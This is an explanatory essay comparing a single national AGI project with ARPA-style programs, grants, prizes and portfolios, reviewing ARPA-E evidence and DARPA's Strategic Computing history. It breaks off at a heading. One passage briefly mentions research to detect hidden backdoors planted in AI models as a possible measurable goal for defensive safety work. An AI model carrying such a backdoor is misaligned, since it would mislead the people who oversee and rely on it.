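# Distributed and ARPA-style alternatives to a centralized AGI project

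## What are the alternatives to a single national AGI project?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some government advisers think the state should organize its development directly. The most concentrated version of this idea is a consolidated project, in which one government-led organization pools a country's leading AI computers, staff and secrets, much as the Manhattan Project pooled American work on the atomic bomb in the 1940s. The main alternative is a distributed approach, in which a government pursues its AI goals through many separate organizations. It supports them through research programs modeled on the Pentagon's DARPA, temporary non-profit teams, grants of computing time, prizes, and portfolios of parallel projects.

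A single national AGI project got its best-known official endorsement in November 2024. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation.

### AGI, compute and weights

Definitions of AGI vary, with practical consequences. The Commission's definition requires systems both to match or beat people in every cognitive domain and to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI that worked as well as a competent accountant, lawyer and chemist might meet the first requirement and fail the second, so the managers of a program with that definition in its charter could argue for years about whether they had finished.

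On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. But the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* page lists a contest for schoolchildren under the term, so the official label doesn't show how capable a system is.

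A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a company feeds text, images and other data to a very large program and repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called model weights, so that its predictions come closer to the data. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, until the order was reversed in January 2025. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that much arithmetic, so companies spread the work over thousands of chips. With 10,000 of them, it would take about four months. Hastings-Woodhouse also cites forecasts that developers could, by 2030,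 train models on 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, concluded that without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. Compute is expensive, which is a reason to pool it, but the number of organizations holding the weights also matters because weights are easy to copy.

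### What a consolidated project would pool, and who would command it

Hastings-Woodhouse describes a centralized AGI project in some detail. She asks how the project's managers could make it less dangerous, and takes no view on whether centralization is likely or wise.

A national project would first need compute. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and can direct the supply of materials and services. By using these powers to claim the necessary chips and data centers, the government could end frontier training everywhere else without nationalizing any company. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the extent of these powers is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The project would presumably also have to get its staff and technical secrets from the same few companies.

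She puts a board of technical experts at the top, sharing leadership with officials from the executive branch. Congress would give the board legal authority to approve or block the training of new models and any expansion of what the systems are allowed to do. Technical teams would report to the board and the officials at fixed intervals, whenever training compute grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones. A separate risk team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and both engineers and leaders could trigger a pause. Each safety research agenda would get its own team, because nobody yet knows which will produce results, so the single organization would pursue several agendas at once.

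Nothing like this exists in the United States today. The similar-sounding "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October 2026 is supposed to coordinate federal agencies and send the president a report on AI risks within 120 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its reported tasks do not include building AI.

### Five ways to spread the work

In an ARPA-style program, one official, the program manager, designs time-limited research, recruits outside teams to do it and steers their work, with wide freedom to move money as results come in. The model comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), founded in 1958. The companies, universities and non-profits that do its research are called performers.

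A focused research organization (FRO) is a temporary non-profit team that exists to produce one defined tool, dataset or technology. Its founders typically choose work that needs more engineers than a university group can hire and that offers too little profit to attract a company.

A public compute grant gives researchers free or subsidized computing time. The researchers usually choose the problem and the method, so the public body that awards the grant controls little beyond who gets the machines and for how long.

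In a prize challenge, a sponsor describes a result in advance and pays whoever delivers it. Contestants bear the cost of failure, so prizes are cheap for the sponsor but unattractive to teams that cannot finance themselves.

A portfolio is a set of projects that a funder backs together so that some successes can make up for the failures. It is more a way of choosing projects across the other four funding channels than a separate channel. It works only if the projects fail for different reasons. If ten teams all rely on the same technique, a flaw in that technique could make all ten fail.

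### Four dimensions

A "Manhattan Project for AI" involves four decisions that are better considered separately: how many organizations do the work, who sets the goal, who owns the compute, and how secret the work is. Arguments about such a project tend to treat these as a single decision.

| | Consolidated project | Today's private laboratories | A DARPA program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of performers | One organization | A handful of rival companies | Usually several teams under separate agreements |
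| Who sets the goal | The government | Each company's managers and owners | One program manager at the agency |
| Who owns the compute | The government, or companies under its orders | The companies and their cloud suppliers | Mostly the performers, who own or rent it |
| How secret the work is | Classified | Trade secrets, though some companies publish weights | Anything from open publication to classified, depending on the program |

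Private competition and a distributed public approach both involve several organizations, but they have little else in common. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI compete, no public official chooses the goal. An argument for a distributed approach therefore does not necessarily support leaving these companies alone, and what rival companies achieve is weak evidence of what a program manager with public money would achieve.

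Real programs also combine centralized and distributed elements. The Genesis Mission, an American program to apply AI to scientific research, began with an executive order in November 2025. Officials compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, the Department of Energy picked 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July 2026, and 342 institutions take part. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. Managers are to cut weak projects on a short cycle, as venture capitalists do, which worries some scientists who do slow basic research. Apart from the rhetoric, the program looks far more like a large ARPA program than like Los Alamos, because it has a central goal but many performers, and its computing comes from both national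 laboratories and technology companies.

### Where frontier work happens and what it costs

Private companies do the frontier work, and private money pays for most of it. In January 2025, the Trump administration announced Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure plan that private investors are to finance (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, Fortune). Huxiu reported in August 2026 that the federal government had committed a little over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, its flagship program for AI in science, and that partners had pledged about $800 million more. Stargate's planned funding is about a hundred times the federal commitment to the Genesis Mission.

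The ratio is rough because Stargate is a multi-year plan whose backers may never spend the full amount, and the Genesis money pays for scientific projects, not for training a frontier model. But no plausible correction would close a gap of two orders of magnitude.

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, compare the costs of earlier national projects in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They estimate that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program each cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion a year at today's scale. The whole federal commitment to Genesis is a twentieth of that annual amount. Chessen and Martell also mention the possibility that training a single model could cost $100 billion by 2027.

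If anything near that figure is right, a distributed program at current levels of public funding cannot pay for its own frontier model. It can pay for safety research, tests, datasets, unfashionable technical approaches and access to computers owned by others. A consolidated project would face the same cost, so either Congress would have to provide funding on the scale of Apollo or the government would have to commandeer what the companies have already built.

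### The main positions

The Commission's recommendation is less specific than its headline. The commissioners asked Congress for authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies", and for a "DX Rating" for AI supplies, the top grade in the system the Defense Department uses to make suppliers fill its orders ahead of others. The recommendation does not include merging the companies or asking them to share models. Congress could follow it fully and end up with five firms on federal contracts, all working toward one centrally set goal.

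The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has also shifted its emphasis away from an AGI project. The technology chapters of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, cover China's use of data and its bid to control AI supply chains. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the 30 new recommendations and does not mention an AGI project. On AI, the commissioners now want security reviews before sensitive American users adopt open-weight Chinese models, and proof from exporters that selling advanced chips to China does not leave American buyers short.

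In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose a crash project mainly on geopolitical grounds. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They reject a hands-off policy, a moratorium, and a national drive for monopoly, in which they include a Manhattan Project. They argue that if the United States tried to build a means of dominating a rival state, the rival would sabotage the attempt by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by striking data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their "multipolar strategy" combines it with measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to keep the country competitive. In an interview with Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Hendrycks gave the simpler reason that neither side can count on a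 substantial lead.

In the multipolar world Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the poles are states, so their argument does not really support the case for "broadly distributed research" that Nolan's article attributes to them. Five American companies racing to superintelligence on federal money would presumably alarm Beijing about as much as one government laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues object to the race for dominance and largely leave open how many American organizations should do the research. They describe corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way.

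Even people who favor deterrence see problems with it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race and discusses deterrence and cooperation as promising strategies. It accepts that deterrence of the kind MAIM proposes could hold back the most advanced systems for a while, but doubts that it could halt progress for good. It also warns of military escalation, because if the leading projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A heavily guarded national project would be the most likely to become that hard to hack or sabotage.

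Chessen and Martell accept the idea of a mega-project but want it to be civilian, public and broad, like Apollo rather than the Manhattan Project. Their program would spread AI through schools, small firms and health care, fund safety and security research, build national data resources and expand energy supply. It would also fund alternatives to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current frontier models, in case China reaches AGI by a route that American companies have neglected. That last proposal is the closest any of these positions comes to an ARPA-style portfolio.

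Chessen and Martell's case against secrecy rests mainly on trust. They write that nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet the public turned against it because people associated it with weapons and feared radiation. The analogy is suggestive but a bit thin, since high construction costs also slowed nuclear power. They also argue that a contest of giant building projects would favor China, which is strong in construction and energy. That counts against their own plan too, which includes a large energy build-out. Apollo had central leadership, since NASA set the goal and the schedule, though contractors did much of the work. On the four dimensions, Chessen and Martell disagree with the Manhattan model far more about secrecy and the breadth of the goal than about who is in charge.

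### Four tests

Speed is the time a country needs to get the AI capabilities it wants. Chessen and Martell would also count the time it needs to put them to use, because they expect the country that applies AI most widely to gain the most. A structure that develops AI fastest could still be slower to get it adopted.

Safety is the chance that developers will notice and fix dangerous behavior in a system, and be able to stop if they cannot fix it. Competing developers may rush, while a single project has no domestic rival to catch its mistakes. The research organization Forethought has analyzed this trade-off at length.

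Security is the ability to keep model weights and methods from thieves and hostile states. Weak security can lead to proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors, but so can publication and independent development.

A national effort is resilient if it can keep working when part of it fails, is attacked or loses funding. Resilience can conflict with security. A government that moves all its frontier work to one site has fewer entry points to guard, but a saboteur of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues describe then has only one site to attack.

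## How does an ARPA program work, and does it do better than ordinary grants?

Scientists outside the funding agency make most of the decisions about ordinary research grants. Researchers propose projects, a panel of other experts scores them, the agency funds the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out, and the winners manage their own work. An ARPA agency gives many of those decisions to its program managers.

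The Pentagon created DARPA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to protect the United States from further technological surprises. The US government later copied the model for homeland security, intelligence and, in 2009, energy. Most of the quantitative evidence on the model comes from the energy agency, ARPA-E. It collects conventional review scores but lets its managers ignore them, so researchers can compare choosing projects by score with choosing them by managers' judgment. It has also given a few researchers access to its internal records. DARPA is much harder to study. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, knew of only two academics who had ever worked with internal access to its archives.

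### The life of a program

Program managers serve fixed terms, three to five years at DARPA and three at ARPA-E, where they are called program directors. Both agencies can hire outside the normal civil service rules, so they can recruit quickly and pay more. Recruits come from universities, companies and other parts of government, and they leave when their term ends, so nobody builds a career inside the agency by making safe choices. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that former program directors said the deadline motivated them. They also liked being able to back roughly 20 projects at once, compared with two or three at even the largest venture capital firm.

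A new program manager first looks for "white space", a promising technical area that companies and other public funders have neglected. The manager talks to many people and holds workshops for researchers who would not normally meet, then sets a numerical target. In 2010, for example, ARPA-E asked for a complete electric-car battery system that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost $250 or less per kilowatt-hour, at a time when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200. The target did not specify a chemistry, and the winning teams worked on new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium.

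The program director then pitches the program to the agency's leaders and the other program directors, whose job is to attack it. Several former directors told the Academies that the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. The leaders either accept the program or tell the director to think about it further. Azoulay and colleagues report that design can take up to 18 months of a 36-month contract, so a director typically creates only one program.

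Once the agency announces the program, applicants usually submit a short concept paper, and the agency encourages those with the better papers to write a full proposal. By the end of 2015, ARPA-E had received 10,227 concept papers and 2,335 full applications, and about 5 percent of applicants got through both stages. At ARPA-E, outside experts score each full proposal, and applicants answer the criticisms. The program director then recommends a set of projects to the head of the agency, who nearly always agrees. DARPA's program managers don't have to consult outside reviewers.

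Suppose the program has $30 million, a typical sum at ARPA-E, and the director splits it equally among ten teams. Each gets $3 million, or about $1 million a year if the work takes three years. Before starting, each team negotiates technical milestones with the director. It then reports every quarter and receives a rating of green, yellow or red. Green means the project is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed a milestone important enough to put its survival in doubt. In the Academies' data, 55 percent of quarterly ratings were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red. A yellow project had a 21 percent chance of turning green by the next quarter and an 8 percent chance of turning red.

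The director can respond by changing the project's budget, deadline or milestones, or by cancelling it. In practice, directors expand projects far more than they cut them. The average project gained $0.2 million and half a year, and at least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or deleted. ARPA-E ended only 25 projects early. The Academies' chapter gives two counts of completed projects, 440 and 234, so the cancellation rate was about 6 or 11 percent, depending on the count.

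A director who spends 18 months on design has 18 months left, but the projects run for two or three years, so a successor often has to finish them. In the Academies' data, 70 percent of projects changed director at least once, but those projects were no more likely to end early or finish with a red rating. This may be because support contractors, who stay on between directors, keep things running. Or a director's judgment may matter mostly at the start, in choosing the problem and the teams, and later supervision may depend less on any one person than admirers of the model suppose.

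### Four elements

Azoulay and colleagues reduce the ARPA model to four elements: organizational flexibility, bottom-up program design, discretion in choosing projects, and active management of those projects. Flexibility covers a short chain of command, special hiring rules and unusually loose contracting. DARPA managers can use contracts exempt from normal procurement terms to get millions of dollars to a researcher "practically overnight".

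Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the elements of the ARPA model only work well together. A director who backs a risky proposal against the reviewers' advice needs the power to stop it if it goes badly, and a person good enough to be trusted with that power may not take a job without it. An agency that copied only the discretion might therefore do worse than the original. This is plausible, but they offer it as an untested hypothesis.

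Giving program managers discretion also has drawbacks. The agency's quality depends heavily on whom it hires, and hiring would be especially hard for an AI program, which would have to compete with frontier companies for the same people. Because results may arrive after a manager has left, a failed program doesn't necessarily hurt the manager's next job, so the main check is the manager's reputation among other researchers. The process also depends on scientists sharing unpublished ideas with an official who could mishandle them.

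### Three conditions, and why scaling fails two of them

Azoulay and colleagues set three conditions for using the ARPA model, which are useful to someone deciding what to fund. One is that the research must serve a mission with measurable goals. They doubt that the American BRAIN Initiative, which aims at "revolutionizing our understanding of the human brain", would suit an ARPA agency, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain.

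The technology must also be young. Azoulay and colleagues describe progress in a technology as an S-curve, in which performance depends on the total effort put in. Performance improves slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off. ARPA programs belong at the beginning of the curve, where the technology exists but few people have worked on it.

Finally, something must be keeping private firms from developing the technology themselves. New energy companies need a lot of capital and have to compete with established suppliers from the start. Defense firms may be unable to sell a secret product to anyone else. In the pharmaceutical industry, by contrast, a start-up can take a drug through early trials and then sell itself to a larger company. By that reasoning, ARPA-H, the health agency created in 2022, should look for areas of medicine where start-ups have no such buyer.

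Azoulay and colleagues call the ARPA model "a poor fit for a program focused on extending an existing technological paradigm". Its managers back rival approaches, tolerate controversial proposals and shift money as results arrive because it is uncertain which route will work. When engineers already know the route and the returns are steady, these practices matter less than capital, a stable staff and good engineering.

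Scaling up current AI models is that kind of work, since developers train ever larger versions of a known design, the transformer. Progress is fairly easy to measure, so the mission condition is arguably met, but the technology is no longer neglected and private investors are eager to fund it, as the $500 billion plan for Stargate shows. Scaling may also cost far more than an ARPA agency can spend. Chessen and Martell think a single training run might cost $100 billion, which would pay for more than 3,000 programs of $30 million each. DARPA's annual budget for outside research, about $3 billion in 2018, would cover 3 percent of that run.

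Scaling may still succeed, and ordinary investors want technologies on the steep part of their curve. The choice between a consolidated AGI project and a set of ARPA programs therefore depends on whether larger versions of today's models are enough to reach AGI. If they are, ARPA programs are no substitute for a huge training effort, public or private. If AGI needs ideas that companies are ignoring, a consolidated project built around scale could miss them, and cheap programs spread over several ideas become much more attractive.

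Some work on today's models may still qualify. A company that finds a way to make AI safer pays the full cost but shares the benefit with its rivals and the public, so there is reason to expect companies to do too little of this research. The difficulty is setting a measurable goal. "Understand what a model is doing" resembles the brain example, while "find 95 percent of the hidden backdoors planted in a model of a given size" resembles the battery target. Success would depend largely on whether program managers could write goals like the second without leaving out what matters.

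The conditions are advice drawn from experience, and DARPA hasn't always followed them. In the late 1980s the federal government sent $100 million a year through the agency to SEMATECH, a consortium of 14 American semiconductor companies that wanted to improve domestic chip manufacturing. The industry was mature, and the companies matched the federal money. But SEMATECH was a pooled industrial project and had little in common with the program described above except that DARPA funded it.

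### Do program directors choose better than reviewers?

The most detailed test of managers' discretion is *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024). It uses ARPA-E's records of 1,216 full proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015, each scored by about three outside reviewers. For each program, Goldstein and Kearney compared the proposals the director chose with the same number of top-scoring proposals. If the director chose nine, for example, a conventional panel would presumably have rejected any that were not among the nine with the highest average scores.

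Of 165 completed ARPA-E projects, worth $393 million, 55 percent would not have been funded if directors had strictly followed the review scores. If the directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been close to 69 percent, the share of full proposals that ARPA-E turned down. The directors did give the scores some weight. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if they had chosen strictly by average score.

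Among proposals with the same average score, directors also tended to prefer those on which reviewers disagreed, and one enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal more than one hostile reviewer hurt it. Reviewers' use of the word "creative" predicted selection even after Goldstein and Kearney controlled for the score. However, they tested 15 words, and "creative" appeared in only 2 percent of reviews, so this is weak evidence of how directors think.

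Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent difference between projects above and below the line in publications, patent applications or signs of commercial progress, such as private funding or a new company. They conclude that directors got more uncertain and creative research without sacrificing short-term results.

That conclusion is a little generous to the agency. With only 165 projects, the estimates are imprecise. Projects from below the line were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a margin of error from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Projects with one very low score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, a statistically significant difference. The larger problem is that ARPA-E never funded the high-scoring proposals its directors rejected, so nobody knows what they would have produced. The comparison shows that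 the directors' unorthodox picks did about as well as their orthodox ones, but it can't show whether either group beat the portfolio a panel would have chosen.

Research on ordinary peer review offers evidence both for and against letting a manager overrule reviewers. The Academies cite a randomized study in which evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals, which supports overruling them. They also cite a study of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, in which grants with scores one standard deviation worse led to 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents. Because reviewers' scores help predict results, a manager who ignores them needs relevant knowledge that the reviewers lack.

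### Does active management help?

An earlier paper, *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), looked at how directors managed projects after funding them. Directors changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that lost time or money then produced less than others that ended up at a similar size, so a smaller budget alone doesn't explain the gap. Most likely, directors picked out weak projects, although losing part of a budget halfway through is disruptive and could itself reduce what a team produces.

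There is also evidence for giving scientists more freedom. Azoulay and two co-authors found in 2011 that biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which lets them choose and change their own direction, published more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose federal grants tied them to aims set in advance. ARPA teams have less freedom than either group. Azoulay and colleagues argue that an ARPA agency gives the freedom to explore to the manager instead, who can try a new field and fail in it. That seems a fair description of the trade, which is a good one if the manager understands the field better than the teams do. This is more likely when the goal is a cheaper battery than when it is a discovery nobody has imagined yet.

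### Twice the patents, but no clear business advantage

A 2018 study that Azoulay and colleagues summarize comes closest to a direct comparison with ordinary grants. ARPA-E awards led to patents more often than similar awards from other parts of the Energy Department, and to publications at least as often. They were also more likely to produce both, which suggests that ARPA-E funds work between basic and applied research, while the department's other offices tend to specialize in one or the other.

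*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, *Nature Energy*, 2020) is the most careful comparison of companies. It compares 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with three groups: applicants that ARPA-E had turned down but publicly encouraged, start-ups funded by the Energy Department's office for efficiency and renewable energy, and other young clean-technology firms. The whole sample has 1,287 companies. Because over half of the ARPA-E firms already had patents or venture capital before 2010, the study adjusts for both, and for each firm's age and field.

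After their awards, the ARPA-E companies filed patents at about twice the rate of similar firms, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times. Neither the rejected applicants nor the companies with ordinary departmental awards showed any such advantage, so money alone doesn't seem to explain it. But the ARPA-E firms were no more likely to survive, go public or be acquired. They may have raised more venture capital, but the estimates run from 0.7 to 5.1 times what comparable firms raised, so they could have raised somewhat less or much more.

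Goldstein and colleagues say they can't tell whether the award made companies more inventive or program directors were good at spotting companies that were going to be inventive anyway. Only random assignment of awards among eligible firms would settle it. They add that skill at spotting such firms would be valuable in itself, since even experts and venture capitalists find technical success hard to predict. But the difference matters a lot to a government deciding whether to copy the model, because if directors mainly spot firms that were already going to be inventive, the public has paid for some inventions that it would have got for free.

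The weak business results lend support to the White House budget office, which proposed abolishing ARPA-E on the grounds that private investors were "better positioned to finance disruptive energy research and development". Goldstein and colleagues respond by citing interviews by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Investment firms told the auditors that they generally don't back unproven technologies, and one public company said its managers wanted a return of at least 20 percent a year. Riskier companies may also be more likely to apply to ARPA-E. If so, an award that helps them do as well as safer firms has done some good, even though a comparison of the two groups would show no advantage.

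An ARPA-funded project can also meet its goals and still fail commercially, because the expensive stage comes after the grant. Natron Energy, which had ARPA-E funding for sodium-ion batteries, announced a $1.4 billion factory in 2024, failed to find investors for it and closed the following year, according to Grist, an environmental news outlet. Grist blames the 2024 election for cooling private interest in electric vehicles. By contrast, Fervo, a geothermal company that ARPA-E had supported by 2019, went public in 2026 and is signing deals with Google to power data centers.

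### What the 2017 and 2026 reviews found

The National Academies, which advise the government on science, have reviewed ARPA-E twice. The first review, described in *ARPA-E Making Progress Toward Achieving Mission, Says New Assessment* (2017), found that a quarter of project teams or technologies had attracted further funding, about half had published in peer-reviewed journals and about 13 percent had obtained patents. The committee judged that the agency was on course but too young to have transformed anything.

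That review isn't independent of the research described above. Goldstein and Kearney did its statistical analysis as consultants, and Azoulay and Erica Fuchs sat on the committee. Kearney has since become an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, as he discloses. These ties are no reason to distrust the numbers, and several of the papers openly describe their weaknesses. But together the studies are closer to one group's work on one agency's early records than to four or five separate confirmations.

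In August 2026 the Academies published a second evaluation of ARPA-E. According to the National Academies' summary, they recommended that Congress keep funding the agency reliably because it reduces the risk of new technologies and makes private investment more likely. By their count, ARPA-E has spent more than $4.2 billion on over 1,700 projects (Hiar, 2026, *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*). The projects have produced at least 173 companies, which have raised a further $15.2 billion from private equity investors. Grist adds that funded projects were much more likely than rejected ones to win patents and further investment, and that about 40 percent of grants drew other companies into the same technology.

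Comparing ARPA-E's winners only with rejected applicants can make the agency look much more effective than it is. In the 2020 study by Goldstein and colleagues, rejected applicants raised venture capital at about a tenth of the rate of similar firms that had never applied. The winners did far better than the rejected firms, but only about as well as other firms.

Prochaska (2026), in *Unlocking the next source of US energy dominance*, gives the same $15.2 billion total for private follow-on funding and says that it came from nearly 270 of the 1,700 projects. Conner Prochaska directs ARPA-E, so he has good reason to present the figures favorably, but they show that about 84 percent of projects attracted none of that money. He counts any commercial funding that arrived after the award, whether or not the award contributed to it.

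### Judging an agency by its rare successes

The ARPA model's designers expect a low success rate. They hope that one or two enormous successes will justify everything else, as the internet and satellite navigation arguably did for DARPA. But relying on so few successes makes the agency very hard to judge.

DARPA's record is subject to survivorship bias. People remember the internet better than the programs that led nowhere, and much of the list of DARPA's successes comes from a report the agency commissioned for its fiftieth anniversary. Without the agency's archives, outsiders can't work out what share of its projects succeeded. They also can't test whether universities and companies would have built something like the internet a few years later without DARPA.

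Supporters reply that the failures don't matter much when a few successes are so large. They have a point, since a funder that produced the internet and a thousand failures has done better than one that produced a thousand modest successes. But this is a weak defense of the ARPA model in particular, because any large funder that has existed for decades can probably point to a spectacular success and excuse its failures the same way.

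Evidence that an ARPA agency does better than an ordinary grant agency would come in slowly. Suppose one ARPA project in 1,000 transforms an industry, compared with one in 2,000 at the ordinary agency, which would be a huge difference in practice. After 1,700 projects, about as many as ARPA-E has funded, the ARPA agency would still have an 18 percent chance of having had no such success, against 43 percent for the ordinary agency. Exactly one success would be very slight evidence for the ordinary agency, which would have that result about 36 percent of the time, compared with about 31 percent for the ARPA agency.

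Azoulay and colleagues reach a similar but more general conclusion, that nobody can measure the frequency of one-in-a-thousand ideas quickly enough to help a legislature decide on a budget. Evaluators instead rely on patents, papers and investment, which appear within a few years and are useful early signs of progress. But an agency that knows it will be judged by these measures has a reason to prefer projects that reliably produce patents, which is close to the caution the ARPA model was supposed to avoid.

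Budget politics make this worse. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), the Trump administration asked for $200 million for ARPA-E, down from $460 million the year before. The Academies noted in 2017 that the agency sets aside the full cost of each project at the start, because Congress might give it nothing the next year. DARPA, with roughly ten times the money and little risk of abolition, can run a series of related programs for decades until a set of technologies is ready. ARPA-E can't do this, and neither could a new AI agency with a small and uncertain budget. Such an agency might copy DARPA's program managers and quarterly reviews exactly and still be unable to sustain work for as long as DARPA's famous successes took.

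Azoulay and colleagues suggest that existing agencies vary the length of managers' terms, the frequency of reviews, and the size and duration of projects, and then compare the results. An AI program could go further at little cost. Its director would fund the favorites, then fund a random selection of the proposals that narrowly missed, and track the funded and unfunded near-misses for ten years. The study would include too few teams to detect a success as rare as the internet, but it would show how much of the ARPA advantage in patents and investment comes from the program and how much from picking teams that would have done well anyway.

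## What have ARPA-style programs achieved in AI?

The nearest precedent for a public AGI program run through outside contractors is DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which lasted from 1983 to 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is a history of the program based on interviews and documents, many of them kept by former employees. DARPA commissioned the history but stopped funding it because a new office director thought a favorable account would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. The historians never got full access to the files, but they saw far more than most outsiders could.

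### The plan for machine intelligence

DARPA's official plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for defense. The computers were to run ten billion instructions a second and to see, hear, speak and think like a person. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew the research as a pyramid. Shared equipment and services for researchers formed the base, followed by microchips, new computer designs and AI software, with machine intelligence at the top. University and company teams would work on every layer, and advances in each layer would support the layers above.

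Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to get the money from a Congress worried about Japan's "Fifth Generation" computer program. He promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, a "Pilot's Associate" for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that Kahn considered such promises somewhat futile because research is so uncertain. Cooper's approach won the funding, but the published plan contained both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable of products, and nobody reconciled the two.

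DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, or roughly $100 million a year. It funded many teams, as an ARPA agency normally does, but unlike ordinary ARPA projects, theirs depended on one another. If an ARPA agency funds ten teams to build a better battery, they can work separately, and the program succeeds if one of them does. In Strategic Computing, the AI software needed the new computers, the computers needed the chips, and the Army's vehicle needed all of them.

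Roland and Shiman put DARPA's failure rate at perhaps 85 percent. If each of the four lower layers of the pyramid had an independent 15 percent chance of success, all four would succeed about once in 2,000 attempts, while at least one would succeed almost half the time. These numbers are only an illustration, because the layers weren't independent and research is rarely all-or-nothing. But funding many teams doesn't spread the risk if the program needs all of them to succeed.

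### What DARPA got for a billion dollars

DARPA did not achieve machine intelligence through Strategic Computing. By the early 1990s its managers had turned to building faster supercomputers, and hardly anyone noticed when the program ended in June 1993. Roland and Shiman's verdicts on the program's individual parts are much more mixed.

| Part of the program | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle (Army) | DARPA cancelled it, though Carnegie Mellon University kept developing its NavLab vehicles |
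| Pilot's Associate (Air Force) | DARPA cancelled it after it had produced some useful components |
| Battle management (Navy) | The Navy got two working planning and analysis systems |
| Speech recognition and language | Researchers met or exceeded the 1983 goals, and the technology reached military and commercial users |
| Expert systems, which reason from rules supplied by specialists | Researchers never combined the different reasoning methods in one general-purpose program |
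| Computer vision | Researchers found no method that consistently turned camera data into a coherent picture |
| Massively parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors | The machines worked but were very hard to program for most uses |
| MOSIS, a chip-making service | University researchers could design and test their own chips |

DARPA added some applications during the program, including a logistics planner called DART. People have credited DART with saving enough money in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of the program's spending on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat the claim without vouching for it. They conclude that the program failed as a coordinated effort to achieve machine intelligence but probably spent its money as effectively as any other government research program.

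John Alic, who reviewed the book in *Issues in Science and Technology* under the title "Computer technology", thinks it would be misleading to call the program a failure. He argues that its goals were mixed and kept changing, and that there are few ways to measure such an effort. That seems too forgiving, since DARPA stated a clear goal in 1983 and missed it. Alic's evidence on the computers is also discouraging. Thinking Machines, whose computers became the program's emblem, sold 90 percent of its machines to federal agencies or defense contractors. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

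The program's managers also left out computer networking at first, although DARPA had built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. By the time they added it in the late 1980s, the National Science Foundation had taken the lead. Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding. The criticism is easy to make in hindsight, but the omission shows that a billion-dollar plan can organize a whole field of research and still leave out its most valuable part.

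### Bad management or immature science?

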